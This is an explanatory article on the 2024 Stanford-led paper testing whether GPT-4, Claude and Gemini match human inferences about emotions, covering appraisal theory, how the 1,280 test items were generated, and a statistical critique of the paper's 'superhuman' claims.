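# Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models: the 2024 paper by Gandhi, Gerstenberg, Ong, Goodman and colleagues

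## Affective cognition and the question the paper asked

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) is a research paper on whether AI models reason about people's emotions the way people do. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on very broad data, that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers asked three such models (versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) and 567 human participants short questions about people in everyday situations, then compared the answers. The models tended to choose the answer that most people chose.

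Seven of the paper's eight authors are at Stanford University. Kanishk Gandhi, Zoe Lynch, Kayla Patterson and Sharon Wambu list their field as computer science, Tobias Gerstenberg and Jan-Philipp Fränken list psychology, and Noah Goodman lists both. The eighth, Desmond Ong, is a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin. They posted the paper on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers released without waiting for peer review), on 18 September 2024, and a second version the next day. In February 2026 they posted a rewritten version, which used a newer Claude model and had a more cautious main claim. Ong's publications page still listed the paper as a preprint in October 2026.

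The paper draws on several lines of research. Ong and Goodman had been studying lay theories of emotion, ordinary people's ideas about how feelings work, since at least 2015. Gerstenberg studies how people judge what caused what. Gandhi, Fränken, Gerstenberg and Goodman had already used language models to write tests of social and moral reasoning for other language models.

### Reasoning about what someone else feels

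The term "affective cognition" comes from Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), who defined it as "the collection of cognitive processes that involve reasoning about emotion". It means working out what other people feel, why they feel it and what follows from it.

Gandhi and colleagues explain the idea with the example of Amy, a high school student applying to college. She hopes to attend the state college nearby, while her parents would prefer a private one that teaches the liberal arts. Suppose the private college admits her and the state college rejects her. Someone who knows her wish and the result can predict her disappointment. A friend who knows her wish and sees her disappointment, but has not heard the result, can infer that the state college rejected her. Another friend who knows the result and sees her disappointment, but does not know which college she preferred, can infer that it was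 the state college. Any two of the result, the wish and the emotion are therefore evidence about the third.

Amy has been admitted to a college and is unhappy about it, so a memorised association between "admitted" and "happy" would give the wrong answer here. To infer how she feels about the result, one has to know what she wanted.

This is why Gandhi and colleagues separate affective cognition from emotion recognition, the task of reading a label off a face, a voice or a piece of text. A program that marks a photograph as "sad" or a product review as "negative" does emotion recognition. They class such tasks as perception, because the photograph or text is supposed to contain everything needed for the label. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), including Ong, draw the same distinction in *Visual Affect Analysis*. The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, though. In *Computational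 Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) counted emotion recognition as one kind of affective cognition, probably the easiest, and pointed out that people do it imperfectly. Intense joy and intense distress can produce similar facial expressions, and people from different cultures read the same expression differently.

Affective cognition also differs from having emotions. Amy's friend can be in an excellent mood and still work out that Amy is disappointed, and a model's correct answer about Amy is no evidence that the model feels anything. Affective cognition is also different from empathy, which in ordinary use involves sharing another person's feeling or caring about it. Good reasoning about emotions helps both a kind friend and a manipulator. When Ong and colleagues listed what the skill is good for in 2015, they included both healthy relationships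 and "scheming for political power".

### Why the same event produces different emotions

Two students can receive the same rejection letter and feel different emotions. Appraisal theory, a family of theories in psychology, explains this by proposing that people evaluate an event along several dimensions that matter to them, and that this evaluation, called an appraisal, shapes what they feel.

One dimension is goal congruence, or whether the outcome is what the person wanted. Amy is disappointed by the rejection because she wanted to get in. Another is perceived control, or how much she thinks she could influence the outcome. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that she might feel regret or frustration if she believes her own application was mostly to blame. Expectations also matter. If she is certain she would get in on a second try, she will feel less disappointed and more motivated to apply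 again. A 2024 meta-analysis by Gerard Yeo and Ong, which the paper cites, found 47 dimensions in the research literature and related them to 63 emotions and other affective states.

Appraisal theory began as an account of the person who has the emotion, but research on affective cognition applies it to the observer. People know at once that someone who spills a coffee, misses a bus or falls off a bicycle will feel bad in a similar way, even though nobody could store a separate fact about the emotional effect of every possible event. Ong and colleagues proposed in 2015 that observers reduce an event to a few features, such as an unexpected loss, and predict the emotion from those. In their 2018 review they called this process "third-person appraisal".

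An observer's appraisal can go wrong in two ways. The observer may consider the wrong features, for instance by applying the norms of one culture to a person from another. Or the observer may consider the right features but be mistaken about what the other person believes or wants. In the review's example, Sally gets a glowing performance review, and Bob fails to predict her surprise because he thinks she knew about it beforehand.

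Research on affective cognition therefore studies what people think about emotions, whether or not they are right. Gandhi and colleagues likewise test whether an AI model draws the same inferences about Amy that people do. Their test cannot show whether a real Amy would feel as people expect.

### An intuitive theory that runs in both directions

People are thought to have an intuitive theory of emotion, which would explain how the same knowledge can serve all three of the people who reason about Amy. In their review, Ong and colleagues draw on work by Gerstenberg and Joshua Tenenbaum to describe an intuitive theory as a set of concepts, together with beliefs about how the things they refer to cause one another. In the theory of emotion, roughly, an outcome combines with a person's beliefs and desires to cause an emotion, which in turn causes facial expressions and actions.

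Causes run one way, but inferences can run either way. A wet lawn is evidence of rain even though lawns do not cause rain. The standard tool for reasoning backwards from effect to cause is Bayes' rule, which for an outcome and an emotion reads:

P(outcome | emotion) = P(emotion | outcome) × P(outcome) / P(emotion)

The left side is the probability of an outcome given the observed emotion. The first term on the right is the forward knowledge of how likely this emotion would be if that outcome had occurred. The second is how likely the outcome was to begin with. Dividing by the overall probability of the emotion makes the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. Ong and colleagues illustrate the rule with a conscientious friend whom you find crying. Failing an exam would certainly make her cry, so the first term is high. But she no longer takes classes, so the second is close to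 zero, and you look for another explanation.

Saxe and Houlihan (2017) reached a similar view in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, through the study of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. They argue that a face seen in isolation is too ambiguous and noisy to explain the specific emotions that observers attribute to people. Observers arrive at these emotions by inferring how a person appraises an event in relation to her goals, her beliefs, her moral values and the burdens she bears.

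Ong, Zaki and Goodman tested the backward direction in 2015 with a gambling game. They first needed to measure the forward direction, so they had 100 people watch stick figures spin wheels, each with three possible cash prizes. After each spin, participants used nine-point scales to rate how strongly the figure felt eight emotions, including happiness, anger and disappointment. The ratings depended on both the size of the prize and how it compared with the wheel's average payout. Participants also expected a shortfall to hurt more than an equal surplus would please. The researchers later estimated from a larger pool of data that each dollar above the average added about 0.02 points to rated happiness, on top of the effect of the prize itself, and each dollar below it subtracted about 0.05.

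In the backward experiment, 122 new participants watched the wheels spin, but a grey square hid where each one stopped. Sliders showed how strongly the figure felt each of the eight emotions. The participants then judged how likely the figure was to have won each of the three prizes. The researchers calculated the same probabilities with Bayes' rule. The size of each sector on the wheel gave the prior chance of that prize, and the first group's ratings gave the chance of seeing those emotions if the figure had won it. The researchers fitted only one number to the new data, which set the amount of noise.

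The calculated probabilities correlated with the participants' judgements at 0.81. When the researchers split the judgements in half, the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.90, so the model came fairly close to the best result the data allowed. One group's forward judgements predicted another group's backward judgements, as one would expect if both rest on the same theory of how outcomes cause emotions.

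But the game is much simpler than Amy's situation. Every gambler wants more money, so participants never had to infer what a gambler wanted, and the authors acknowledged that a fuller model would need to include inferences about goals. Their model is also an "ideal observer", psychologists' term for a model that specifies which conclusions follow from certain assumptions and evidence, but not how a human mind reaches them.

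Later, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled how observers predict 20 emotions in players of "Split or Steal", a game in which two people each decide whether to share a pot of money or try to take it all. Here the observer also has to think about the players' motives. Other work tested how people use facial expressions. In another 2015 experiment, Ong and colleagues found that a Bayesian combination of the prize and the gambler's face predicted people's judgements better than either clue alone. But Goel, Jara-Ettinger, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, found that people combine faces and context less than the theory suggests, and that how much they do so depends on the person and the emotion. A shared intuitive theory is therefore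 a useful approximation, but people do not all apply it in the same way.

### What earlier tests of language models lacked

If people have a theory with a known structure, one can list the inferences it permits. Ong and colleagues did this in their 2018 review. They wrote out all 47 inferences in their diagram that involve emotion, removed 26 that reduced to simpler ones, and sorted the remaining 21 into six categories. They then added a seventh for reasoning about what might have been. Applied to Amy, the categories look like this:

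| Kind of inference | What the observer knows | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Amy's expression, or something she does | Her emotion |
| Third-person appraisal | The colleges' decisions, and what she wanted and expected | Her emotion |
| Inferring causes | Her emotion, and perhaps what she wanted | The colleges' decisions |
| Combining cues | Several clues that may conflict, such as a rejection and a smile | Her emotion |
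| Reverse appraisal | Her emotion, and usually the decisions | What she wanted or expected |
| Prediction | Her emotion | Her expression, or what she will do next |
| Counterfactual reasoning | The decisions and her emotion | How she would have felt if the decisions had been different |

The review dealt with models of human reasoning. A few years later, researchers began to test large language models on emotion, mostly by giving the model a vignette, a short story about a person in some situation, and asking it to infer the person's emotions or appraisals. Gandhi and colleagues cite several such studies from 2023 and 2024, one of which Ong co-wrote. They call the first results promising but object that the studies had no principled way of defining which kinds of affective inference exist and no systematic way of testing a model on each.

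Both shortcomings limit what we can conclude from a good score. A model that names Amy's emotion correctly may still be unable to infer her wish from that emotion, and a test with questions only about emotions will not reveal this. A single vignette also doesn't show which details the model relied on. We can check whether it took Amy's wish into account only by adding a second story in which nothing but the wish has changed.

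Gandhi and colleagues also had a practical reason to want better tests. According to Anthropic figures they cite, about 3% of conversations with Claude are affective, with users seeking relationship advice or help with loneliness, for example. The authors estimate that general-purpose chatbots may hold millions of such conversations a day. To test whether modern AI models can understand emotions, "making the same inferences that humans do", they turned a causal diagram of the intuitive theory into 1,280 questions, in which they could vary one element of a story at a time and ask about another.

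## How the questions were built from a causal template

A causal template is a diagram of what causes what in a story, with the particulars left blank. Gandhi and colleagues took theirs from the intuitive theory of emotion, in which an outcome and two appraisals together produce an emotion, and the emotion produces a facial expression. The researchers could fill in the same template with a student waiting for a college letter or a hiker caught in snow, and so produce many stories with one known structure.

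Gandhi and colleagues drew the causal template, had a language model fill in its blanks for each situation, and then assembled the pieces into questions.

### Filling in the blanks

For the college story, the researchers chose goal congruence and perceived control as the two appraisals. The language model wrote a line of background to introduce Amy and two opposite sentences for each blank. Amy wants to go to the state college rather than the private one, or the other way round. She thinks she can influence the admission decision, or that it is mostly random. The state college admits her and the private one rejects her, or the reverse.

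The story gives Amy's wish and the colleges' decisions, and the reader has to compare them to work out whether the outcome is congruent with her goal. It states her sense of control directly, as one of her beliefs.

The researchers took the emotions from a table based on appraisal theory, so the language model that wrote the sentences about Amy never had to predict how she would feel. It wrote "Amy wants to go to the private college and not the state college" by following instructions to produce the opposite of a sentence it had just written. In principle, a model that couldn't infer that rejection hurts could have written all the sentences about Amy. If the questions had instead encoded a language model's own judgments about emotion, the models being tested might have found them easier to answer.

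The researchers prepared labels for two pairs of appraisals before they asked any participants:

| First appraisal | Second appraisal | Theory-assigned label |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome is what the person wanted | Person feels in control | Joyful |
| Outcome is what the person wanted | Person feels little control | Grateful |
| Outcome is not what the person wanted | Person feels in control | Frustrated |
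| Outcome is not what the person wanted | Person feels little control | Disappointed |
| Outcome seems safe | Person expected it | Relieved |
| Outcome seems safe | Person did not expect it | Surprised |
| Outcome seems unsafe | Person expected it | Resigned |
| Outcome seems unsafe | Person did not expect it | Devastated |

The lower half of the table covers stories like Sarah's. She is hiking alone on a difficult mountain trail and expects pleasant weather, but she meets snow at the summit, or fog in the alternative outcome. The researchers wanted outcomes that are neither safe nor dangerous in themselves, so the danger depends on what Sarah believes. Either she thinks she can cope with fog but not with snow, or she thinks the opposite. According to the table, she is devastated by the snow if she fears it, and surprised if she fears only fog.

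Some of these labels are debatable. People usually feel grateful to someone, but a student who thinks admissions are mostly random has nobody in particular to thank and might just feel lucky. People usually feel relieved when something worse seemed possible, so relief is an odd label for an outcome that was both safe and expected.

Gandhi and colleagues scored the models against the participants' most common answer to each question, not against the labels. The two often differed, especially in the stories about safety. The labels still appear in the questions, because any emotion given as a clue comes from the table.

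### From eight scenarios to 1,280 items

Two wishes, two beliefs about control and two outcomes make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. The table of labels then fixes the emotion in each:

| Amy wants | She thinks she can influence the decision | College that admits her | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes | State | Joyful |
| State | Yes | Private | Frustrated |
| State | No | State | Grateful |
| State | No | Private | Disappointed |
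| Private | Yes | State | Frustrated |
| Private | Yes | Private | Joyful |
| Private | No | State | Disappointed |
| Private | No | Private | Grateful |

Every scenario contains four facts: the wish, the belief about control, the outcome and the emotion. The researchers made each item by leaving out one fact and asking for it. In one item from the second row, the reader learns that Amy wanted the state college, thought she could influence the decision and got into the private college, and has to say how she feels. In the other three items, the reader learns that she is frustrated and has to say which college admitted her, which college she wanted, or how much influence she thought she had. Eight scenarios with four omissions each give 32 text items.

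A second set of 32 items adds pictures of faces, so each background story yields 64 items. Ten stories deal with goal congruence and control, and ten with safety and expectedness. The 20 stories yield 1,280 items in total.

Half of the items include a face. In total, 320 items ask for the emotion, 320 for the outcome and 640 for one of the appraisals. The emotion questions have four answer options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The others have two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

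### What a reader needs for each answer

The eight scenarios are balanced so that simple shortcuts fail. Admission to the state college occurs once with each of the four emotions, so a reader can't infer how Amy feels from the outcome alone. Comparing the outcome with her wish narrows the choice to two emotions, such as joyful and grateful, and the reader then needs her belief about control to choose between them. Someone who ignored control would match the theory-assigned labels about half the time.

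Questions about the wish or the outcome require much less detail about the emotion. Whether Amy is frustrated or disappointed about getting into the private college, she wanted the state college. One example printed in the paper uses a variant of the story in which Amy wants to go to Stanford and has applied to Harvard only to please her parents. GPT-4 is shown her face and asked which university admitted her. It describes the expression as disappointment or sadness and, because either emotion is negative, concludes that she got into Harvard.

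The model still has to combine two facts. A reader who always assumed that people get what they want would answer exactly half of these items correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Inferring perceived control requires telling joyful from grateful, or frustrated from disappointed. Knowing only that Amy feels good doesn't help, because she feels good in two scenarios with control and in two without it. But the specific emotion is enough to answer without the rest of the story. In the table, "joyful" and "frustrated" always go with control, whichever college Amy wanted and whichever admitted her. A language model could answer from a learned association between the word "grateful" and a lack of control, without using the events.

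So an item about Amy's wish tests whether a model can combine a rough reading of her emotion with the facts, while an item about her control tests whether it can tell similar emotions apart. A high score on the wish items is weak evidence that a model understands the difference between frustration and disappointment.

In the stories about safety, the pleasantness of the emotion is a less reliable guide. If Sarah is surprised by the snow, the reader can more or less infer that she did not expect it, but little about whether she thought it dangerous, since people can be surprised by danger too. A participant who knows only that she was surprised could reasonably pick either answer.

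### The faces

The researchers based the pictures on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system describes an expression as a combination of action units, small movements such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. Gandhi and colleagues chose action units for each emotion and rendered the faces with a game engine (Unity according to their text, Unreal Engine according to a caption). They told the models that the image showed what the person in the story felt, and instructed them to attend to the expression and ignore physical appearance.

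The paper is less clear about whether a face replaced the emotion word or accompanied it. The authors call the faces "another source of information in all the queries", which suggests that the word stayed. But they also report how well models infer appraisals from expressions "instead of emotions", and the printed examples about Amy and Sarah have a face and no emotion word. Most plausibly, the face replaced the word in questions that gave the emotion as a clue, since a model could otherwise have ignored the picture and read the emotion from the text. In questions that asked for the emotion, the face was probably an extra clue.

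On this reading, the faces make some items easier and others harder. When the question is how Amy feels, her face is an extra hint, because the researchers matched it to the emotion the theory assigns. When the question is how much control she thought she had, the reader must tell a joyful face from a grateful one, which probably few people could do.

The faces also always match the story, so no item shows Amy smiling about a result she did not want. No question is about what Amy's face will look like, what she will do next, or how she would have felt if the colleges had decided differently. Of the seven kinds of inference that Ong and colleagues listed, the items cover third-person appraisal, inferring causes and reverse appraisal, along with an easy form of combining cues.

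### Two earlier tests made the same way

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced the three-stage method in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), where they used it to test reasoning about beliefs. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The researchers varied whether Noor sees the swap, and asked what she believes is in the pitcher or what she will do. In some items, they described her action and asked what she must have believed. Their test set, BigToM, has 5,000 items, made from 200 filled-in templates with 25 conditions each.

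If Noor misses the swap, the right answer is that she still believes the pitcher holds oat milk. A model could give that answer because it understands that she didn't see the swap, or because it overlooked the swap itself. The researchers therefore gave credit for this item only if the model also answered correctly in the paired version, which changes one sentence so that Noor sees the swap. In other control items, they replaced the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, to check whether any interruption would change the answer.

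GPT-4 wrote the stories and was also one of the models tested. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the test circular, because a model can write each step of a situation and still fail to infer a step that someone has removed. Their results support this. When GPT-4 had to work backwards from Noor's action to her belief in stories it had written itself, with no worked example and no instruction to reason, it got both the seen and the unseen case right only 40% of the time. It also scored about as well on a set written by Claude 2 as on its own, and outscored Claude 2 on that set.

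As a further safeguard, the emotion study took the emotions from the researchers' table and the reference answers from human participants. In BigToM, GPT-4 wrote the answer options along with the story, so the answer key depended on its ability to predict what a person would believe or do.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to moral dilemmas. Noor is now an architect who can renovate a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. The researchers varied whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor causes it or fails to prevent it. These three factors give eight conditions, which across 50 scenarios make 400 items.

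In this study, GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when the researchers asked for both kinds of harm in a single response, so they had to request each separately and check the results. A model that writes the parts may therefore not need insight into emotions, but it must follow the template's structure. In Sarah's story, for example, it must come up with two kinds of weather that are about equally threatening. If it had chosen snow and sunshine, readers could have guessed which one she feared without any clue about her feelings.

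The other weakness is that readers add assumptions that the template doesn't control. One hundred participants rated items from ten of the scenarios, and it made no clear difference to them whether Noor acted or failed to prevent someone else from acting. The other two factors had the predicted effects, but these were rather small. Fränken and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that readers assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not. Readers of Amy's story may likewise assume that a student admitted to a good private college will soon get over her disappointment.

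### Limits of the design

The 1,280 items all come from 20 background stories, so the test is narrower than its size suggests. The 64 items about Amy reuse the same few sentences, and if something about college applications pushes people or models towards a particular answer, it affects all 64. Each type of question, such as the text items that ask for the emotion in the stories about goals and control, has 80 items from ten stories.

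The appraisals are also coarse. Amy has either influence over the decision or little influence, and each story varies only two of the 47 dimensions that Yeo and Ong found in the literature. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few appraisals and scenarios, and argue that the same procedure could generate many more. It could, but each added two-valued appraisal would double the number of scenarios. With two wishes, two outcomes and five other two-valued appraisals, Amy's story would have 128 scenarios instead of eight, and the researchers would need a defensible emotion for each.

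Participants also had to choose one emotion out of four. In the 2015 gambling experiments, people rated eight emotions separately, so they could report that a gambler was somewhat happy and a little disappointed. Amy's story seems to call for this kind of answer, because one college has rejected her and another has admitted her. But a reader who thinks she is both frustrated and disappointed has to pick one.

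## How closely the models matched people

Gandhi and colleagues based their answer key on responses from 567 participants. Each of the 1,280 items received about 20 responses, and each person answered roughly 45 items. The key for each item was the most common response, and model-participant agreement is how often a model chose that response.

The researchers also scored the participants by comparing each person's response to an item with the majority response among everyone else who answered it. Inter-participant agreement is the proportion of responses that matched.

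### Why theory did not supply the key

Scoring the models against the researchers' theory-assigned labels would have penalized them for answering as people do. On the emotion questions in the stories about safety, participants agreed with one another 69.38% of the time, but the labels matched participants' most common answers only 41.49% of the time.

But the labels still served as clues in the other questions. A participant who has to work out whether Sarah met snow or fog may have to reason backwards from the clue that she is "resigned", an emotion most people might not have predicted. Odd clues like this, rather than different ideas about how emotions work, may be one reason people agreed less about outcomes in the safety stories (76.10%) than in the stories about goals (91.67%).

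### The scores

The paper's revised version covers GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 3 Opus. The main tests used a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model's answers vary least. The table shows percentage scores that the authors highlight, all for items without faces. GPT-4's emotion score comes from the first version.

| What to infer | Stories | Guessing | People | Model |
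|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Safety and expectedness | 25 | 69.38 | 70.96 (GPT-4) |
| Outcome | Goals and control | 50 | 91.67 | 80.88 (GPT-4) |
| Outcome | Safety and expectedness | 50 | 76.10 | 89.20 (Claude) |
| What the person wanted | Goals and control | 50 | 86.09 | 88.61 (GPT-4) |
| How much control the person felt | Goals and control | 50 | 72.79 | 86.75 (Claude) |
| Whether the person thought the outcome safe | Safety and expectedness | 50 | 70.31 | 60.93 (Claude) |

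GPT-4's errors about outcomes in the goal stories are hard to explain as reasonable alternative readings. For example, if Amy wanted to go to the state college and is disappointed, she did not get in. More than nine in ten participants gave the majority's answer to such questions, while GPT-4 missed it on about one in five. Gemini did much worse, scoring 58.43% in the first version, not far above guessing.

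Claude's 14-point lead on control is less impressive than it looks, because the emotion word alone is enough to answer those items.

The two large leads over people, on control and on outcomes in the safety stories, were on questions where people often disagreed. The largest gap in people's favour was on the question where they agreed most. Judgements of safety are an exception, because people disagreed there too but Claude scored lower than they did.

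### Step-by-step reasoning and faces

The researchers ran each model with two prompts. One asked for an immediate answer, and the other used chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step first. Chain-of-thought prompting raised agreement with people by 6.9 points overall, though it did not help in every condition. The gain was much larger for GPT-4 when it inferred what the person wanted, where its score rose from 71.14%, well below people, to 88.61%, slightly above them. That makes sense, because writing out the steps lets a model combine Amy's mood with the colleges' decisions.

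Each type of question also has six scores, because three models were each tested with two prompts. If the best of the six beats people, that is weaker evidence than if a model chosen in advance had done so.

Showing the models faces raised their agreement with people by 8.9 points on emotion questions, but lowered Claude's score on one set of outcome questions from 87.01% to 73.14%. The face probably replaced the emotion word in those outcome questions, so Claude would have had to read the expression before reasoning from it. The models also did worse at inferring appraisals from faces than from words.

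In the safety stories, people's agreement about outcomes rose from 76.10% with words to 83.58% with faces. Perhaps a worried face was a clearer clue than the word "resigned".

### What "superhuman" meant

In their original abstract, which is still on Gerstenberg's lab page, Gandhi and colleagues called the models "superhuman" in some conditions, meaning that "they better predict modal human judgements than the average human". Their example in the text is Claude 3 Opus, which scored 78.82% on emotions in the safety stories when using step-by-step reasoning, compared with 69.38% for people.

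A model can count as "superhuman" without doing very much. Suppose 20 people answer ten items, and on every item 14 choose A and six choose B. The 14 always match the majority of the others and the six never do, so inter-participant agreement is 70%. A model that always picks A scores 100%. One that picks A on only eight of the ten items scores 80%, which is still "superhuman" even though it gave the minority answer twice.

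If 70% of participants choose answer A, a model that imitates people perfectly, answering like a randomly chosen participant, also picks A 70% of the time. It scores 70% on average, which only ties with people. To beat them on this measure, a model has to choose the majority answer more often than individual participants do.

GPT-4 may well answer like an average observer. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of events with ratings from the people who had described the events and from outside readers. On 20 of 21 appraisals, GPT-4 was closer to the average reader than to the person who had described the event. The readers differed a good deal among themselves, and a system that answers like their average will match the majority more often than most individual readers do.

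Groups of people have the same advantage over individuals. If nine new people, each with a 70% chance of choosing A, voted on an item in the example, the majority would choose A about 90% of the time. The nine would beat the "superhuman" model even though none of them is better than average. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) pooled answers to emotion recognition tests by plurality vote and found that groups of people outperformed groups of GPT-4o answers.

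Participants read a story and gave their own judgment; they also weren't asked to predict what most people would say. Someone who thinks Amy is frustrated may know that most people would call her disappointed, but the study didn't measure this.

"Superhuman" usually suggests getting closer to the truth than people do. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) explains how to support that claim when only human labels are available. The model's lowest possible accuracy must be higher than the average person's highest possible accuracy, with both estimated against an unobserved true answer. The emotion study has no true answer separate from the majority's, so the first version's claim is about predicting a consensus. It does not imply that Claude understands Sarah's feelings better than people do.

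### What happens when people split evenly

Another quirk of the human score is that it falls to zero when people split evenly between two answers, because each person is compared with the majority of the others. If ten people choose A and ten choose B, each person who chose A is compared with nine others who chose A and ten who chose B, and so does not match the majority. The same happens to everyone who chose B, so all 20 people score zero on an item where a coin flip would seem to deserve half.

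This problem doesn't affect a model's score, because the model's answer is not among the votes. If the code breaks a tie by picking one option, the model has an even chance of matching it, and if the code accepts either option, the model is always marked right. If eight of the 80 items of some type split evenly, people would score five percentage points lower than they would under a rule that gave half credit for ties, while the model would lose nothing.

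With 20 votes, exact ties are rare when opinion is clearly on one side. If 70% of people in general favour A, a 10 to 10 split comes up about 3% of the time, compared with about 18% if 50% do. Ties would therefore distort the results most on the questions where people disagree, which are also where the models have their largest leads. With an odd number of votes, such as ten to nine, removing one of the ten leaves the rest tied, so the code also needs a tie rule for people.

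The paper does not state a rule for handling ties, and only the code could show how much they matter. Such a rule is easy to state. For example, the formula in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) counts an even split as a yes. That paper also compares a model with each person only on the statements that person rated, so both are compared on the same statements.

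### How precise the scores are

GPT-4's 80.88% on outcomes comes with a 95% confidence interval from 78.83 to 82.93, a margin of about two points either way. For a proportion p over n independent observations, the usual margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A margin of error of two points requires a sample of about 1,400, but only 80 text items ask about the outcome in the goal stories. The score of 80.88 also looks odd for 80 items, because if each item counted equally, every score would be a multiple of 1.25 points.

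The most likely explanation is that the analysis has one row for every participant's response, so it counts each of GPT-4's answers about 18 times. The reported significance tests are consistent with that number of rows. Repeating an answer adds no information about how GPT-4 would do on a new story. With n = 80, the margin of error is 8.6 points, and the interval runs from about 72% to 89%.

The table below applies this correction to the main comparisons. The calculation is not in the paper and is worth checking against the code and data. It gives the human scores the same uncertainty as a model's, which probably overstates their error.

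| Comparison | Difference in points | Margin with 80 items |
|---|---|---|
| Control: Claude above people | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Outcome, safety stories: Claude above people | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| Outcome, goal stories: GPT-4 below people | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Safety: Claude below people | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Wishes: GPT-4 above people | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| Emotion, safety stories: GPT-4 above people | 1.6 | 14.2 |
| Wishes: GPT-4 with reasoning above GPT-4 without | 17.5 | 12.1 |
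| Outcome: Claude with faces below Claude without | 13.9 | 12.2 |

Claude's two leads over people are larger than their margins of error, as are GPT-4's gain from reasoning and Claude's drop when faces were included. GPT-4's deficit on outcomes barely exceeds its margin, while Claude's deficit on safety does not exceed its own. GPT-4 is indistinguishable from people on wishes and emotions. The paper's first version gave a lead of 9.4 points as an example of a "superhuman" score, but that lead is smaller than its margin of error of about 13.5 points.

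Models and people answered the same items, so an item-by-item comparison would be more precise if both found the same ones hard. But the 80 items share ten stories, so they provide less information than 80 unrelated items would. The narrow results could easily no longer hold in an analysis that accounts for this.

Two smaller errors are further reason not to rely on the printed intervals. The first version prints the same human score, 91.67%, with two different intervals, and the revised version pairs one of Claude's new scores, 88.05%, with an interval left over from the earlier text. Neither error changes the overall findings.

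In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (November 2026) present a method that would address several of these problems. They note that individual people also miss the majority label, so a model's score against that label means little by itself. They draw a small panel of human answers for each item, replace one with the model's answer, and compare the agreement within each panel. They repeat this many times with resampled items, so that the result properly accounts for the number of items. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a small margin, 10% by default.

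An earlier method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each annotator in turn and checks whether it beats at least half of them. This requires the same people to answer every item, which Gandhi and colleagues' participants did not do. Omar and colleagues' newer test doesn't require this, and about 100 items are often enough. In their trials, which covered many tasks besides emotion, language models that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings.

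### Comparing the whole spread of answers

The most common answer to an item doesn't show how divided participants were. The answer key is A whether 19 of 20 people chose A or only 11 did. In the revised version, Gandhi and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions of answers. They drew 20 samples from each model and used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far its answers were from the participants'. This distance is the smallest possible total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves, that turns one distribution into the other. For two options one unit apart, it equals the difference between the model's and the participants' shares of A answers.

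The models came closer to people than a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. A model can easily do this without reproducing any of the variation in people's answers. If 90% of people choose A on a two-option question, a uniform guess is 0.40 away from them, while a model that always chooses A is only 0.10 away. Across two-option questions, a model that always gives the most common answer is closer than the uniform guess whenever more than 75% of people, on average, choose that answer. With four options, it can be closer with less agreement. If people split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and all options are one unit apart, this model is 0.30 away and the uniform guess is 0.45 away.

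A second group of people is a more demanding reference point than a uniform guess. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use both in *CogGym*, a project that includes Gerstenberg and Ong and covers a large collection of psychology experiments. For the second reference point, they split the participants into random halves and measured how far apart the halves were. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the best model was 0.10 away from people on text experiments, while the two halves were 0.05 apart. Wu and colleagues also found that a model's answers barely vary when they ask it the same question repeatedly. For this comparison they instead asked each model to estimate how a group of people would answer.

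## Does agreement show a human-like understanding of emotion?

Gandhi and colleagues conclude from the agreement between models' and people's answers that models which do well on these questions have an understanding of emotion. They don't set out the argument step by step, but it rests on three premises. First, the models choose the most common human answer about as often as people do. Second, they do so whether they are inferring emotions from events, events from emotions, or a person's wishes or beliefs from both. Third, the questions are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and they are closely matched, so changing one sentence about Amy's wish changes the right answer.

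This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for the items about control, which can be answered from the emotion word alone. The new sentences also describe familiar situations, since models are trained on a great deal of text about college applications and bad weather on mountains, and about how people feel in both.

Even if all three premises hold, "human-like" can mean different things. Suppose 14 of 20 readers say that Amy is frustrated and six say that she is disappointed. A model gives the same typical answer as people if it says "frustrated". It has the same spread of answers if it says "frustrated" about 70% of the time, or can at least estimate that 70% of readers would. It reaches its answer in the same way if it works from Amy's appraisals, as people are thought to do. The paper's main scores measure agreement with people's typical answers. The matched questions give some evidence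 about how the model reaches its answer, but they can't show what happens between the story and the answer.

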